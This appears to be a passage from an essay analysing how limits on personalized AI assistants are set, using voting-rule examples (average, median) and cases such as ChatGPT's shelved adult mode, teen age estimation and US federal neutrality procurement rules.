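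Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models also works in layers. Anthropic sets the outer limits, the *operators* who build products on Claude can adjust its behavior within them, and the people who use those products can adjust it further where operators allow. Anthropic may also add guidelines on subjects such as medical advice or cybersecurity, which should never conflict with the constitution. In the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany, a legal scholar, praises the document for stating its hard constraints and priorities openly. He notes that it is open even about an awkward point, that Anthropic's own interests generally take precedence over those of operators and users.

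*The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) proposed a general scheme of this kind. The law forms the outermost layer and rules out content such as incitement to genocide. Within the law, each organization sets its own limits according to its ethics, strategy or profits. Users can adjust whatever remains. One developer might let people build an assistant with far-left or far-right values, while another might permit only centrist positions.

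*Personalisation within bounds* (2023), which presents an earlier version of the scheme, points out that a bound can also require something, such as presenting several viewpoints on whether to legalize cannabis. The paper leaves open which principles should decide whether a restriction belongs in the outer layer or the middle one. Kirk and colleagues regard the choice of bounds as a normative question that technical work cannot settle.

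### Who gains from a wider or narrower limit

Suppose users care only about their own assistants and lose a point of satisfaction for each point between the setting they want and the one they get. If $t_i$ is what user $i$ wants and $B$ is the upper limit, the user's loss is

$$\max(t_i - B,\; 0).$$

With a limit of 7, a user who wants 9 loses 2 points and gains from every increase up to 9. A user who wants 5 loses nothing whether the limit is 7 or 10. Raising the limit never hurts users who care only about their own outcome, so a company that surveyed only such users would hear no objection to removing it.

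People who want tighter limits must have other reasons. Some want to protect third parties, such as the tenant who receives threatening letters. Others want to protect users, as parents do when they ask for limits on a teenager's assistant. A few may want a limit on their own assistant because they don't trust their later choices, like the listener who knows a favorite singer will distract them from work. They need a limit they can't lift in a weak moment, which an ordinary setting doesn't provide.

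Usage data shows only one side of this dispute. A provider can count the users who ask for 9 and get 7, but no setting lets people ask for everyone's limit to be lowered to 5. They have to say so in surveys, in the press or in court. A company that set its limits from usage data alone would therefore tend to keep raising them.

Most people's views on a limit probably mix both concerns. Take a user who wants 9 for their own assistant, loses the square of the distance when the limit stops short of that, and also loses $h$ points for each point of the limit because of what other people might do with their assistants. Up to 9, this user's total loss is

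$$(9 - B)^2 + hB,$$

which is smallest at $B = 9 - h/2$. If $h$ is 4, the user's preferred limit is 7, although they would like a setting of 9. This person isn't being inconsistent, and asking for a limit of 7 would be an honest report.

As with feedback that trains the shared model, one opinion among a million about the limits matters little to someone who cares only about their own assistant, but may still matter to someone who cares about everyone's. Concern for others can also lead people to favor wide limits. For example, a user who wants a bluntness of 5 may believe strongly that other adults should be free to choose 10.

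### Setting a limit by average or by median

Suppose five people each name the limit they think best, and their honest answers are 5, 6, 7, 9 and 10. The average is 7.4. If the person who wants 9 asks for 10, the average rises to 7.6, which is closer to what they want. The median stays at 7, because their honest answer was already above it.

| | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| All five are honest | 7.4 | 7 |
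| The person who wants 9 asks for 10 | 7.6 | 7 |
| Everyone asks for whatever serves them best | 6 | 7 |

In the last row, the two people who want the lowest limits both ask for 0 and the other three ask for 10, so the average is 6. One person wants exactly 6, but three of the five would prefer 7. Under the median, honesty is already a best choice for each of the five.

A company that wants to be more cautious than the median allows could adopt the second-lowest answer, which is 6 here. This rule also gives nobody a reason to lie, since people who want more than 6 can't raise the limit by asking for more, and the person who wants 5 can't lower it by asking for less. In effect, four of the five people must accept a limit at least that high before the company adopts it.

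None of these rules protects against a change in who takes part. If two people who want 10 join the original five, the median rises from 7 to 9 even though everyone has been honest. A campaigner who can't gain by exaggerating can still gain by recruiting others or opening extra accounts. The median also leaves out people who don't use the product but are affected by what its users do, unless the company asks them.

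The protection fails in other ways when several limits are linked. Suppose three people set two limits from 0 to 10 and take the median of each: $x$ for how explicit an assistant may be, and $y$ for how strictly the company checks ages. The first two people want 4 and 9 for explicitness, and 2 and 3 for age checks. The third would like 8 for both, but cares most that the checks keep up with the content. Their loss is

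$$(x - y)^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}(x - 8)^2.$$

If the third person asks honestly for 8 and 8, the medians are 8 for explicitness and 3 for age checks, and their loss is 25. If they ask for an explicitness of 4 instead, the medians are 4 and 3, and their loss falls to 5, so they gain by requesting a much tighter limit than they think best. Taking a separate median for each limit would remove this incentive if people judged each limit on its own, but some people will accept one limit only if another is set a certain way. For example, someone may tolerate assistants that argue for the far left only if those assistants may also argue for the far right.

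The median also removes the incentive to misreport only if preferences are single-peaked, and people's preferences about limits may not be. Suppose two people want explicitness limits of 3 and 8. A third most wants a complete ban, a limit of 0, but prefers 8 to 3 because they think a limit of 3 would give parents a false sense of safety. If the third person honestly asks for 0, the median is 3, so they do better by asking for 10, which raises the median to 8.

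### Adult content in ChatGPT

Real disputes over bounds have been quite unlike these small elections. OpenAI's February 2025 revision of its Model Spec already gave users more room. The company's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) stressed customization and freedom to create "without arbitrary restrictions", with guardrails against real harm. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the revision, noted that the company had considerably loosened its rules for sexual and other sensitive content.

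In October 2025, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults, on the principle of treating "adult users like adults". The plan covered only text, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. It also had a commercial side. Two months earlier, according to Fortune (2025), Altman was discussing products that could bring growth at the expense of OpenAI's mission and named a "sexbot avatar" as something the company had not built.

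Users who wanted the change said so openly. One post on OpenAI's community forum, *OpenAI: The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*, urged the company to "stop sterilizing art" and introduce an adult mode with age checks. It complained that ChatGPT still said it would never allow explicit content, despite Altman's announcement. As the stake analysis suggests, the pressure to widen the limit came from people who had run into it and from a company that hoped to serve them.

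The opposition came from outside experts who weren't asking for their own assistants to behave differently. OpenAI had formed a council of these experts that same month, and its *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) described their role as advising the company and asking questions. When OpenAI briefed the council on adult mode in January 2026, all eight members objected. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, drawing on Wall Street Journal reporting, they feared that users would become emotionally dependent and that minors would get around the age checks. OpenAI continued with the project anyway.

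OpenAI shelved the feature two months later. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) lists several causes. Some employees doubted that the feature fitted the company's mission. Engineers found that models trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios, which were hard to filter out. Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside", and the article suggests that their objection may have been decisive. OpenAI said it would first do long-term research on explicit chats and emotional attachment. In September 2026, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that adult mode still had no launch date and existing restrictions still applied.

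These accounts describe announcements, advice, petitions and commercial pressure, but contain no evidence that anyone misreported a preference. Some objectors may have disapproved of erotica itself and cited harm to persuade the company, like the opponents of fortune-telling who invented gullible relatives. Press reports can't establish that, and at least one of the harms was plausible. At the time, OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths.

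### Limits that depend on age

The dispute does involve a strong incentive to lie, but about age, which is a fact rather than a preference. If adults get a wider menu than teenagers, a 16-year-old who passes for 19 gets more to choose from. The *fixed menu* condition still fails in the same way, because what the system believes about a user changes what that user can have. The teenager has this incentive even without caring about anyone else's assistant, and a single lie gets them the whole adult menu.

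OpenAI planned to estimate users' ages from their behavior instead of checking identity documents. Engadget reports that at one stage the system mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time, and The Next Web gives an overall error rate of about 10%. Neither figure measures how many teenagers were trying to mislead the system. An automatic estimate is harder to fool than asking users for their date of birth, but it uses ordinary conversation as evidence of age, so an adult mistaken for a teenager has a reason to write differently.

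In August 2026, OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT with tighter limits for younger users. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens*, reports that OpenAI places every under-18 user it can detect in this version, which uses no romantic language and doesn't imply that the chatbot has feelings. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, adds that this version tightens restrictions on self-harm, violence, eating disorders and explicit content. Teenagers or their parents can also choose hours when a study mode comes on by default.

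Elgan, a technology columnist, argued that the launch amounted to an admission that the adult version is harmful and that OpenAI could make it safer if it wanted to. He wanted tighter limits on adults for their own good. Pressure for stricter limits on teenagers also continued. Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, reported in October that Common Sense Media, which reviews media for families, had tested the new version and found that it failed in five key areas. By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI had tightened the limits for teenagers but had not given adults the looser limits it had promised.

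### Political neutrality in US government contracts

The second dispute began with federal rules for buying language models. In July 2025, the White House issued an executive order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". That December, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal purchasing, turned the order into rules that require agencies to ask for models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025) explains that developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's outputs unless the end user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

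That exception matters a good deal for personalization because it presumably still lets a government employee prompt a model for partisan content, such as a speech that argues one side of a tax debate. The rule restricts what a developer may build in without telling anyone, so it limits the model's defaults far more than the options users can choose. OpenAI's Model Spec similarly makes objectivity a default that an explicit instruction can override.

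The rules are also milder than the title of the executive order suggests. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* notes that they don't forbid agencies to buy any particular model, and mainly require vendors to disclose how they build, train and modify their models. The rules exempt certain national security systems and models available under free open-source licenses.

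OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The memo expires in December 2027, two years after it was issued, unless OMB's director decides otherwise. The Department of Energy implemented it in May 2026 through *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026), which covers all new solicitations and orders for language models. The letter stays in force until the department rescinds it, so it could outlast the memo.

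Here too, the administration openly said what it wanted and used its buying power to get it. But the OMB memo also requires agencies to give employees a way to report outputs that violate the principles, and some employees could gain by misreporting. An employee who wants the office assistant to lean toward their own party could report balanced answers as biased, with almost no downside for themselves, and hope that the agency presses the vendor to adjust the model for everyone. People who find the answers fair have no reason to write in, so an agency that simply counted complaints would learn mostly about its most dissatisfied employees, whether or not they were honest. None of the documents reports that anyone has tried this, and an agency that reads the disputed answers could catch the crudest attempts.

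### Leaving limits to experts or the law

One could object that concerns about averages and medians don't apply, because companies don't set hard limits by pooling users' reports. OpenAI sets few hard rules, and legislators decide what is illegal. If no rating or setting can influence a limit, the *fixed menu* condition holds for everyday use of the assistant, and a user who wants 9 when the limit is 7 gains nothing by reporting a different number.

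This is a substantial advantage, and it favors keeping limits well away from behavioral data. But people still disagree about the limits, and they take that disagreement to whoever makes the decision. Halpern and colleagues similarly point out that a constitution, the written principles used to train a model, is itself the product of combining people's preferences, "one level up".

At OpenAI, any employee can comment on the Model Spec or propose changes, dozens have written parts of it, and a broad group from across the company approves the final text. Suppose two teams have to agree on a limit. The safety team wants 6, the product team asks for 9, and everyone expects them to split the difference at 7.5. The safety team can bring the result down to 6 by asking for 3. Exaggerating worked the same way in the average of five, but it is more tempting here because each team has half of the influence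 instead of a fifth or a millionth.

A small group can also discourage exaggeration in ways a survey can't. Colleagues can ask for reasons, and they will remember who made impossible demands. OpenAI says that real consensus is often possible when people write down the tradeoffs precisely enough to make their disagreements concrete. That is the company's own account of its meetings, but a person who must defend a number in front of experts will plausibly exaggerate less than one who types it into a form.

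Outside advisers are in a harder position because they can only advise. If they expect the company to discount their warnings, they have a reason to strengthen them, which gives the company a reason to discount them further, as in Crawford and Sobel's account of the user and the provider who disagree about length. Nothing suggests that OpenAI's council did this. Its unanimous objection didn't stop the project, though investors' later objections may have. Taking a decision away from users doesn't necessarily give the people who know most about the harm control over it.

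The law does not settle much either. In Kirk and colleagues' scheme, it excludes only the worst content and leaves the middle layer to each organization. Erotica for adults and political slant both fall mostly in that layer. *Personalisation within bounds* openly relies on providers there. It assumes that, at best, they will act in good faith because responsible limits are good for business and, at worst, governments will regulate them.

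Dissatisfied users can also switch to a competitor. OpenAI expects developers who restrict their customers too heavily to do worse in an open market, and The Next Web notes that smaller companies already sell AI-generated adult content. For a self-regarding user, switching providers works much like changing a default, because any one company's limit can hurt them no more than switching would.

Users' ability to switch providers does not help people who want tighter limits. If OpenAI refuses to offer something and its users get it from another company, third parties are affected in much the same way, and perhaps worse if that company takes less care. Those who object therefore have good reason to seek laws that bind every provider. Even such laws would have limited reach. *Personalisation within bounds* points out that anyone with enough skill and computing power can run an openly available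 model and set its limits themselves.
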